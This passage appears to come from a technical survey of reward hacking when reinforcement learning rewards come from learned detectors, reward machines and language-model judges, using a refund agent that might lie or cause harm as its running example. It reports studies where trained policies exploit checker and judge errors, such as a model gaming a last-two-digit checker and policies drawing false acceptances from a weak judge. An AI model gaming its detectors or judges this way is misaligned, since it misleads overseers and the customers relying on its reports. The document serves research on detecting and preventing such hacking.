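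A reward machine can turn random detector errors at each step into a bias towards shorter episodes. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that the *harm* and *lie* detectors each have a 1% false alarm rate per step, with independent errors. A careful agent takes 20 steps and closes 95% of cases. A hasty agent gives up early on hard cases, takes 5 steps and closes 80%. Neither ever lies or does harm, and cases that stay open earn nothing. The careful agent gets Ĵ = 0.95 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64 and the hasty one gets 0.80 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72. Training would therefore favour the hasty agent, even though neither detector has a blind spot.

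The result is more favorable for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable surrogate that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. This applies to a developer who only chooses among ten saved versions of an agent, though the developer's own detector is not guaranteed to be such a surrogate. Skalse and colleagues also stress that their definition is strict. A surrogate is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change.

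### Curves that rise and then fall

Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize, lists four ways in which optimizing a measure can go wrong. All four have counterparts in the refund case:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the reply with the best honesty score partly selects for lucky errors.
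- Extremal: optimization pushes behaviour outside the range where the measure tracked the goal, such as towards vague assurances that hardly appeared in the test set.
- Causal: the measure and the goal occur together, but producing one doesn't produce the other. In past cases apologies may have accompanied repairs, and a *repair* detector may have learned to look for apologies.
- Adversarial: an agent deliberately games the measure, perhaps by writing its replies for the judge.

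Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain a drop in true value under optimization. Gao and colleagues assume that a score equals the true value plus independent noise, and that the true value and the noise are both normally distributed. The expected gain in true value is then the gain in score times Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real on average, no matter how strong the selection is.

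Gao and colleagues did see it go down. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and used its preferences to train smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized language models of the GPT-3 series against the proxies. With d = √KL, the score from the large model followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

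where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks in the true score. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. They add that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour at low KL, and the ceiling allows for this. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the true score at any given divergence, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

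These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but later work has found the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for a peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data, which a developer would want when deciding how many labelled lies to collect. Gao and colleagues' formulas also can't apply unchanged to the refund agent, because they fall without limit as d grows and a success rate can't go below zero.

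*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected return is a linear function of this list, and the lists that policies can achieve form a convex shape with flat faces. Training on a proxy first moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is within 90° of the true reward's, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face, it has to turn along it, and the true return may fall in the new direction. The path turns again at each further face, and the true return may start to fall at any of these turns.

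In Karwowski and colleagues' small simulated environments, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This figure isn't an estimate for lie detectors, because the proxies were made by blending random reward functions. They also derive a rule that, given an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved drops below a threshold proportional to sin θ. The rule prevented every fall in their tests but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

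A developer would struggle to estimate θ, because the angle compares two reward functions across the whole environment, including situations that the starting policy almost never reaches. A detector that does very well on the starting policy's replies may still be at a wide angle to the true reward function, and if the assumed θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also recommends restraint, by a different argument. Unless a proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Like Skalse and colleagues' result on finite sets, this shows that a good proxy exists but doesn't identify it.

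### Heavy tails and yes-or-no rewards

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A policy can behave normally except that about c/t of the time it produces an output with an error of size t, which raises its average reward by roughly c. As t grows, these outputs become rarer, and for a heavy-tailed error the KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks to zero. The policy can thus get an arbitrarily high average reward while being almost identical to the starting policy and no more useful.

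This construction doesn't work on the refund machine, which gives a reward of at most 1 per episode. Raising Ĵ by 0.5 through undetected violations alone takes violations in at least half of all episodes, which requires a divergence of about 2.8 nats if p = 0.1%. As κ goes to zero, the ceiling on q falls to p. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But a bound rules out only large gains at almost no divergence. Even with a bounded reward, the ceiling on q is 80% at 5 nats.

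Their reassuring theorem doesn't apply to the refund machine either. It shows that with light-tailed errors, true value keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens, but it assumes that true value has no upper limit and that the errors are independent of it. Yes-or-no labels violate both assumptions. If an episode really failed, the error in its reward can only be 0 or +1, and if it really succeeded, only 0 or −1, so the errors can't be independent of the truth unless they are all 0.

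Design choices can bring heavy tails back. A developer might reward the agent with the log-odds of the detector's honesty score instead of its yes-or-no label, because a graded reward makes learning easier. Log-odds have no upper limit. A reward machine that gives reward for every reported repair, without discounting or a step limit, also has no maximum return. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. In one case they searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the base policy and gained less than 0.03 in reward.

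Related work studies how the goal and the measure correlate among the highest-scoring outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines whether further optimization becomes useless (a weak Goodhart's law) or harmful (a strong one). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign regime, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimization keeps helping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version without the independence assumption. These theories describe what happens as the score keeps rising. With a yes-or-no label, the score stops rising once every episode passes, and the outcome depends on which passing episodes the policy produces.

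### Measuring distance by what the policy visits

A developer can estimate how well a detector agrees with the truth on the starting policy's behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn that into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over the states and actions that the starting policy visits, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there. They prove that

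(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It is the average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 over what the new policy does, with μ and μ₀ the new and old occupancy measures. An action that becomes 1,000 times as common therefore contributes about 999, while in a KL divergence it contributes only ln 1,000, or 6.9.

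The earlier starting policy, with 50% real successes and 0.1% undetected violations, illustrates the theorem if a whole episode counts as one action. The correlation is 0.998. One policy that reaches Ĵ = 1 produces only the episodes that pass, in their original proportions. Its χ² is about 1, and the theorem guarantees that J is at least 97% (the true value is 99.8%). Another policy with Ĵ = 1 produces only undetected violations. Its χ² is 999, so the guaranteed minimum for J drops to almost zero, and its true success rate is zero.

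The example also shows why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL as a penalty. Moving to the good policy requires a χ² divergence of about 1, or a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. A KL limit of 0.69 nats would allow undetected violations in up to 16% of episodes, while a χ² limit of 1 would allow them in only about 3%.

They also object that the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions at each step, because small changes in action can lead to very different states over a long run. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the starting policy, −599 after training without a penalty, −73.4 with the usual KL penalty and −47.6 with the χ² penalty on states and actions. These figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which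 a developer without access to the true reward would have trouble finding.

For a reward machine, the theorem's states must record enough of the conversation to determine both rewards. Estimating r is also difficult in practice. If undetected violations make up 0.1% of the starting policy's episodes, a sample of 1,000 episodes contains one on average, and someone has to recognize it as a violation.

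### Whether training moves towards the errors

Ceilings and guarantees compare two policies without saying how training gets from one to the other. Moya and colleagues study the path. They assume that training follows the exact gradient of the checker's reward and ask when the hacked share h grows, which is the share of undetected violations among the outputs that pass. For each group of outputs, let s be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the group more likely, with G for correct outputs, H for undetected violations and N for rejected outputs. The hacked share grows exactly when

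(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows as violations become more common. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones favours violations even more.

In the simplest policy, with three replies and one adjustable score for each, the first term is −1 and the second is 2h. The share of undetected violations among passing replies then grows only if it is already more than half. If it started at 0.2%, it would shrink, and training on the flawed detector would make the agent more honest regardless of the KL ceiling.

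Real networks use the same parameters for many replies. If training teaches the refund agent to sound reassuring, honest closings and vague assurances may both become more likely, and the vague ones may gain more. In Moya and colleagues' simulations with shared features, when the hacked share began at 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start.

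They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. They had first fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker passed, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of training, the checker passed 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Because the shortcut was so easy and the model started with so many errors, the experiment shows how large the effect can be but doesn't indicate how often it occurs.

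The training record would not have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete log of outputs, labels and gradients has the same distribution whether all passing outputs are correct or only some are, because the true labels never enter the process. No method that uses only this log and the policy, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer undetected violations without losing correct outputs. Experiments are needed to determine how much KL penalties help against deception in practice.

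Additional labels help. Moya and colleagues revealed the true label of some passing answers and trained the model away from the errors, after removing the part of the update that would have changed the overall pass rate. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every passing answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. Their proof requires the checks to cover every kind of error the model produces. A shop could check *done* against its ledger this way, but to check *lie* it would again have to establish what the agent believed.

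The analysis uses an exact gradient, which accounts for every possible output, however rare, but real training learns only from the episodes it samples. If p is one in a million and training samples 100,000 episodes from a policy that hasn't yet changed much, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains an undetected violation, in which case the detector's error never earns a reward. At p = 0.1%, about 100 episodes would contain one. The policy may also drift, for unrelated reasons, towards replies where the detector is weaker, which raises p before any violation has been rewarded. None of these theorems can predict which errors training will reach, though adversarial tests of the detector may give some warning.

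## Experiments on reward machines with learned propositions

Researchers have trained agents on reward machines with learned propositions in two ways, and only the second tests what optimization does to a detector. In the first, the agent receives true rewards, computed with L*, throughout training, and uses the detector only to keep track of the machine state. A shop that used this design would need someone who knew the truth to score every training episode, and during an episode the agent would still have to estimate whether one of its earlier replies had counted as a lie. In the second, the machine computes every reward from L̂ instead.

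### Three ways to track the machine

Li and colleagues' 2024 paper on noisy reward machines uses the first design. Its agents can't consult L*, so they use an abstraction model, which is any fallible estimator, such as a classifier or a sensor, that takes the history of observations and actions as input. An inference module turns the estimates into a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. The policy chooses an action based on the history and the belief. After training, the policy runs without true labels or rewards.

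Li and colleagues prove that the choice of abstraction model does not affect which policy is best, because the true reward doesn't depend on the model's output, and that output is a function of the history, which is already available to the policy. A poor model can therefore make a good policy harder to learn, but it can't give a bad policy a high score. In the second design, a poor L̂ can give a bad policy a high score because the score comes from L̂.

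The paper compares three inference modules. Write h_t for the history up to step t and M for the abstraction model.

- Naive: M names the propositions that hold, and the module updates the machine as if M were always right, so that û_t = δ_u(û_{t−1}, M(h_t)).
- Independent belief updating (IBU): M gives a probability to every possible set σ of true propositions. The new belief in machine state u adds up all the ways of arriving there. It is the sum of ũ_{t−1}(u′) · M(h_t)[σ] over every u′ and σ for which δ_u(u′, σ) = u.
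- Temporal dependency modelling (TDM): M predicts the probabilities of the machine states directly from the whole history.

The toy task Gold Mining shows how the three differ. A robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless, and the robot can't reliably tell them apart. It has only a fixed probability of gold for each cell, which is 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other. The table gives the computed probability that the robot has gold, which it never does at these two cells.

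| Module | 0.6 cell, one dig | 0.6 cell, two digs | 0.3 cell, one dig | 0.3 cell, two digs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBU | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| TDM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In this task, TDM is the same as IBU except that it updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell.

IBU also cannot move belief out of the failure state, because no transition leads out of it. If a refund agent's reply has an even chance of being a lie, IBU moves half of the belief to the failure state, and that half stays there even if the ledger then shows that the reply was true.

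### Errors of belief

Over eight runs per method, TDM performed nearly as well as an agent with access to L* in every environment. A recurrent network that did not use the machine's structure made little progress in any of them. Naive and IBU each worked in some environments and failed in others.

In Gold Mining, Naive agents usually dug at the nearby pyrite cell rated 0.6 and went straight to the depot. IBU agents dug repeatedly in the same cells. TDM agents dug in several different cells before delivering, which, unlike digging again in the same cell, improves the odds of having gold.

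In Traffic Light, a simulated car earns a reward of 1 for collecting a package and another 1 for bringing it home. It receives a penalty on arrival if it ran a red light. Naive agents often reversed through the junction on red, as in Li and colleagues' 2022 example of a car with only a forward-facing camera. IBU and TDM agents faced the light and waited for green.

In Kitchen, a house has three chores, each with a one-in-three chance of being done already. The agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving once all three are done, but it can check them only by going into the kitchen, and opening the door reduces its reward by 0.05. IBU agents often wandered outside and never went in, like the cleaning robot in the 2022 paper. Each chore is more likely to be undone than done, so Naive agents mistakenly treated all three as undone, went in to do them, and solved the task.

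These are errors of belief rather than reward hacking, because the training signal never rewarded the mistakes. Taking pyrite to the depot earned nothing, the car received a penalty if it ran a red light, and waiting outside a dirty kitchen earned nothing. Digging twice in one cell raised the agent's estimate of its progress without raising its reward. But the same labels would encourage reward hacking if they also set the reward. If the car's penalty depended on Naive's record, for example, the car could reverse through every red light without penalty.

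Better training data would not have prevented the Traffic Light error. Li and colleagues first fitted the abstraction models to 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each environment, with true labels. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they then kept refitting the models to the agent's behaviour during training, to test whether the difficulty would remain with almost unlimited data and no distribution shift. It remained, because the car's forward-facing camera doesn't show the light when the car is backing up. Refitting can correct a detector only if its input contains the answer. More transcripts won't help a deception detector if transcripts of that kind don't show whether the agent believed its own statement.

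In a fourth environment, Colour Matching, training made the detector's errors matter less. A robot car has to touch the pillar of a named colour, and the abstraction models were most uncertain near the distance at which a touch begins to count. Only TDM accurately tracked the reward machine's state when the car behaved randomly, yet agents using each of the three modules learned the task. Li and colleagues think that the agents learned to drive closer to the pillars, where the label was clear. True rewards encourage agents to go where the detector is right, but if the reward came from L̂, the car could just as well settle at a distance from which L̂ wrongly reported a touch.

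TDM needs training histories labelled with the true machine state, and Li and colleagues warn that it may perform badly where some transitions are too rare to learn from. The method in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) needs only a correct label for whether each finished episode satisfied the specification. It trains a predictor to estimate, from the history so far, the chance that the agent will satisfy the specification, and passes the predictor's internal features to the policy. The paper proves that if the predictor is accurate to within ε, and any two machine states differ in their chance of success by more than 4ε, the states can be distinguished by the predictor's estimates.

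Once a refund agent has lied, it cannot succeed under L*, so the predictor could learn to recognize that state as long as honest episodes sometimes succeeded. If L̂ determined success instead, the predictor would learn the chance of passing L̂ and would treat an undetected lie the same as no lie.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* falls between the two designs. Its method, Prob-IRM, starts without a reward machine and learns one from noisy traces while the agent trains. It does this with inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that fits the examples. The agent always learns the truth about whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success, which a human supervisor might provide. The step-by-step reward, however, comes from the belief about the machine state. With u_A for the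 success state and u_R for the failure state, the reward at each step is

[ũ_{t+1}(u_A) − ũ_t(u_A)] − [ũ_{t+1}(u_R) − ũ_t(u_R)].

Prob-IRM also adds a shaping reward for apparent progress towards u_A. Without shaping and discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the change in the probability of success minus the change in the probability of failure. A failed episode therefore receives nearly 1 if its sensor readings look like those of a success. Prob-IRM updates its belief by the same rule as IBU, so if Gold Mining calculated rewards this way, a robot could dig five times at the 0.3 cell, deliver a load of pyrite and receive 0.83.

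After each episode, Prob-IRM uses cross-entropy to compare its final belief with how the episode actually ended. If the episode failed and the belief gave the failure state a probability of 0.05, the error is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Once the average error passes a threshold, Prob-IRM learns a new reward machine. A policy that had begun to collect false successes would raise the average error, so this check could reveal a problem that would not show up in the rewards alone.

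The software revises the reward machine and keeps its model of the sensors fixed, which is the right response when the machine is wrong. But if a lie detector misses a certain kind of lie, a dishonest episode and an honest one can produce identical traces, and then no machine can accept one and reject the other.

Training the policy also makes the reward machine harder to learn. As the policy improves, its episodes cluster around a few near-optimal paths, so the learner gets fewer examples of failures and alternative routes. It also gives little weight to rare traces, which might be sensor noise or real but unusual events. To compensate, Prob-IRM generates extra examples from its current machine. These preserve what the machine already encodes about rare events, but they can't add a kind of harm it has never represented.

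A 2024 version of the method stored the value of each action in a table and worked only in environments with discrete states. The October 2026 version uses neural networks and also handles continuous states. It performed about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines and better than recurrent networks across several levels of noise. The method's sensor model has fixed rates of missed and false detections, so these results don't cover an agent that learns to lie in ways a detector misses.

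### Training on the detector's own rewards

In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested training without true rewards as a direction for future work. Some of the same researchers did so the following year in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. There, Li and colleagues use the second design:

1. Fit L̂ to a fixed set of episodes in which every step carries its true labels.
2. Start a new episode, with the reward machine in its starting state.
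3. Let the agent act, apply L̂ to the state it reaches, and feed the resulting labels to the machine, which returns a reward and its next state.
4. Update the policy with that reward and repeat.

The detector is frozen from the second step on. Its only input is the state the agent reaches, so it can evaluate "the box is off the ground" but not a proposition about what the agent did.

One environment, GeoGrid, is an 8 × 8 grid with six objects in random positions, one for each combination of three colours and two shapes. Its five propositions record whether the agent is at a red, green or blue object, a triangle or a circle. The labelled data consist of 5,000 random episodes of 100 steps each. The other environment, DrawerWorld, simulates a robotic gripper with two drawers and three boxes. Its propositions record which drawers are open, which boxes the gripper has lifted and which box is in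 which drawer. The researchers steered the gripper by hand through 350 episodes and never deliberately handled more than one box in an episode. In both environments a hand-written function supplied the true labels.

Rewards in these tasks can be very rare, so the method adds a shaping reward when the agent seems to get closer to its goal. It learns from the labelled episodes how soon the agent could make each proposition true or false, then combines these estimates according to the formula on each machine transition, using the lowest value for "and" and the highest for "or". The rule for "and" always overestimates, because two propositions may each be easy to reach but impossible to reach together.

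Standard shaping never changes which policy is best, even if the estimates are wrong. Li and colleagues left a discount factor out of the formula because this worked much better in practice, but doing so loses part of that guarantee. An agent that moves towards a goal and back again over two steps gains a small net reward, equal to 1 − γ times the change in the estimate (3% of it in GeoGrid). The shaping reward is therefore a second learned signal that an agent could exploit, although the results don't suggest that any agent gained much by doing so.

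The table gives the average return at the end of training, scored by L*, which the agents never saw. The last column shows a baseline that used the same episodes to train a single network to predict the reward for each whole task from the history.

| Task | Highest return possible or known | Full method | Without shaping | Whole-task reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: visit the red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
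| Loop: repeat Sequence as often as possible | 5.36 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Logic: visit all six objects, in a set order of colours | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Safety: visit three colours in order, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Lift-Red-Box: hold the red box up as long as possible | 1,538 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Show-Green-Box: open the drawer if it hides the green box, then lift the box | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

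Safety is the closest of these tasks to G ¬harm. Touching a triangle ends the episode with a reward of −1, so an agent could benefit from any triangle that L̂ failed to report. The result covers five training runs with 100 test episodes each. A score that rounds to 1.00 allows at most one violation in those 500 episodes, because a violation scores 2 points less than a success. After millions of steps of training against a frozen detector, the agents had not found a blind spot they could exploit.

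The detector in GeoGrid may have had no blind spots. It had to learn 384 combinations, from six kinds of object on 64 squares. If the agent and the objects were spread evenly over the grid, the 500,000 labelled steps would contain more than 100 examples of each combination, and training could hardly move the policy into a situation missing from the detector's data. It would be harder to cover every way of misleading a customer, because the number of ways has no obvious limit.

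Li and colleagues also compare the rewards that agents assigned themselves with the true ones. They describe the learned reward in GeoGrid as nearly perfect, and report that in all cases optimizing the learned reward also improved the true return. They did not see the rise and subsequent fall that Gao and colleagues found in their experiments with reward models.

The result of 0.61 on Show-Green-Box is harder to interpret, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. The detector could have made errors, or the agent could have failed to discover the right behaviour. A low true return doesn't prove that an agent has exploited its detector, since the version without shaping scored only 0.23 on Safety with the same kind of learned labels. The proxy–reference gap would help to separate the two explanations. If the agent's own reward showed success in nearly every episode, the labels would be wrong,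 but if it also showed success in about 61% of them, the agent had probably failed to learn the task.

The whole-task reward model in DrawerWorld is a clearer case. Li and colleagues report that the policy trained on it received high reward from the model but a true return near zero. Unlike in a Goodhart curve, the true return had little room to fall, because it started near zero. But an exploited detector also gives high scores to worthless behaviour, and anyone who watched only the training reward would have thought the agent was succeeding.

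Separate propositions did much better than a single judgment of the whole task, probably in part because the data contained more positive examples of them. No labelled episode showed the gripper picking up all three boxes in turn, so a model of the whole task had no successes to learn from. Many episodes showed it picking up one box, and the reward machine specified the rest of the task. With the full method, agents learned to pick up all three. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the whole-task model also had to track the history itself, with a recurrent network. It does give some reason to have a detector label *harm* and *repair* separately instead of labelling whether an episode "went well", provided that the data contain enough examples of each.

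### Language models as labellers and authors

Detectors that need no labelled examples would avoid much of this work. Li and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o as an abstraction model for Traffic Light. They gave it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the car's cell. On 100 recorded episodes of random behaviour, the machine states inferred from its answers were nearly as accurate as those from a model trained on true labels, and much more accurate than those from an untrained network.

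This was a test of perception with a one-word answer. Li and colleagues did not train an agent on GPT-4o's labels, so the accuracy figure describes behaviour that nobody had optimized against the labeller. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might well do better on the pictures. Neither model could detect a traffic light outside the picture.

The same paper mentions work by Tuli and colleagues that comes closer to language. They taught agents to follow LTL instructions in text-based games. They assumed every label was correct, but they used only propositions that the agent could observe, such as whether a player is holding a key. An agent often can't observe whether a character in the game has told the truth.

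Other researchers have used vision-language models, which take both images and text, to provide rewards directly. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues write that these approaches are known to struggle or hallucinate on long, complex tasks, and attribute this partly to a lack of explicit structure. A reward machine would use such a model's outputs on many small questions instead of one large one. Each output might then be more reliable, but an agent would also have more outputs to influence.

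Language models can also write the reward machine. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 English descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks and asked for a reward machine five times per task. The o3 model was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but wrong in all five attempts at Logic, where each machine had one faulty transition. Anyone who can read a reward machine can find a faulty transition before training begins, but a detector has no list of transitions to inspect, and it may make errors on inputs that no one has seen yet.

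### How close these tasks come to harm and lying

Li and colleagues acknowledge that although a formal language is unambiguous about how propositions combine, ambiguity in the propositions themselves "remains a concern", which they leave to future work. They also warn that an attacker could craft inputs that change a proposition's label, so that the agent wrongly treats a subgoal as achieved or a danger as avoided.

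In Li and colleagues' own environments, the propositions were hardly ambiguous. The simulator tracked the position of every box, so a few lines of code could label each step. They suggest that human annotators could label steps where code can't, but annotators labeling *lie* would face the same problem as the detector.

Examples of harm would also be scarcer. A random walk in GeoGrid often crosses triangles, and the people who steered the gripper lifted boxes on purpose. If a refund agent harms customers in 2% of episodes, 5,000 recorded episodes contain about 100 harmful ones, spread over wrongful refusals, wrong amounts, ignored messages and other failures. The shop could stage more, as the researchers did with the gripper, but staged harms may not resemble those an agent would discover in training.

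The largest difference is how much the agent controls the detector's input. The GeoGrid agent can choose whether to step onto a triangle, but it can't make the triangle look like a circle. The gripper has more control because it can put boxes in positions that never appeared in the labelled episodes. A refund agent writes the sentences that its lie detector classifies, and it can rephrase a lie in many ways.

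## Experiments with language-model judges deciding single criteria

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is closer to the refund agent, because the detector reads sentences that the policy wrote. Developers use it for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. They attach a list of criteria to each prompt, and a language-model judge returns yes or no for each one. Several studies from 2026 trained models against such judges while other evaluators graded the same answers, so they measure the proxy–reference gap directly.

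### A rubric as a one-step specification

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion k a weight w_k, which is negative for an undesirable property, and a verdict g_k of 0 or 1. The reward for an answer is

R = [ Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1 − g_k) ] / Σ_k |w_k|,

which lies between 0 and 1. Each criterion is an atomic proposition, and the judge supplies L̂. The matching reward machine has one working state, from which every transition ends the episode and pays the weighted sum. It needs no temporal operators because there is only one step.

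Suppose the shop scored a single reply with weights of 5 for *done*, −3 for *harm* and −2 for *lie*. A harmless reply that closes the case with a lie earns (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 if the judge catches the lie and 1 if it doesn't. In the refund machine, the same reply earns 0 if the judge catches the lie and 1 if it doesn't.

A false yes raises the reward on a criterion with positive weight, and a false no raises it on one with negative weight, as with positive and negative propositions in a formula. Findings about whether training leads to such errors should therefore apply to reward machines, at least for single replies. But a rubric doesn't keep track of earlier steps, and no verdict can put it in a state that it can't leave, so these experiments can't show how errors build up over an episode. They may also understate the incentive to evade a lie detector, because the detector counts for 0.2 in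 this rubric and 1 in the machine.

### Training judges against stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Their algorithm samples 16 answers to each prompt and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not influence training.

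On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Despite the 83% agreement, more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's yes verdicts in medicine were wrong before training began. According to the panel, the untrained answers met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected about 7% of all medical criteria, which left roughly 18% correctly accepted, and it wrongly accepted about 10%.

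Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to see what training added. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because a criterion on which the judge's verdict varies has many chances to count as newly accepted, even if the policy has learned nothing.

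Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical prompts, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues tested these sizes only with the weak judge.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's medical score rose from 25% to 38%, then fell to 36% by step 450. The score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weaker judge therefore still improved the model on these measures, despite the slight decline later in training.

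*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger fall. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to prompts not used in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the hardest HealthBench prompts, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On research questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Throughout steps 400 to 600, the training judge gave the model about 95% or more on its training prompts.

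By step 600, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were acceptances of criteria that Claude Sonnet rejected. On the medical test it accepted 41.5% of the criteria Sonnet rejected, and rejected 2.5% of those Sonnet accepted. On the research questions the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same judge on untrained answers, its error rates on medical criteria were 10% and 7% in the two directions. The policies and references differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the policy having moved towards errors that earn reward. The two studies are also not fully independent, since they share an author, a source of training rubrics and the weak judge.

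### What the judges wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts.
- In 35% the judge read into the answer a claim or an explanation that wasn't there.
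- In 29% the answer was on the right topic but made a different or vaguer claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A better judge of this kind may therefore make the same kinds of errors less often.

In the most common type, at 33%, the criterion required both A and B but the answer supplied only one. A reward machine could handle some of these cases by asking the judge about A and B separately and combining the results with "and" in the formula. Nobody tested this in these experiments, and it would not help with the other types. For example, the judge could still accept a vague reply such as "your refund is moving through our system" as a statement that the shop has paid.

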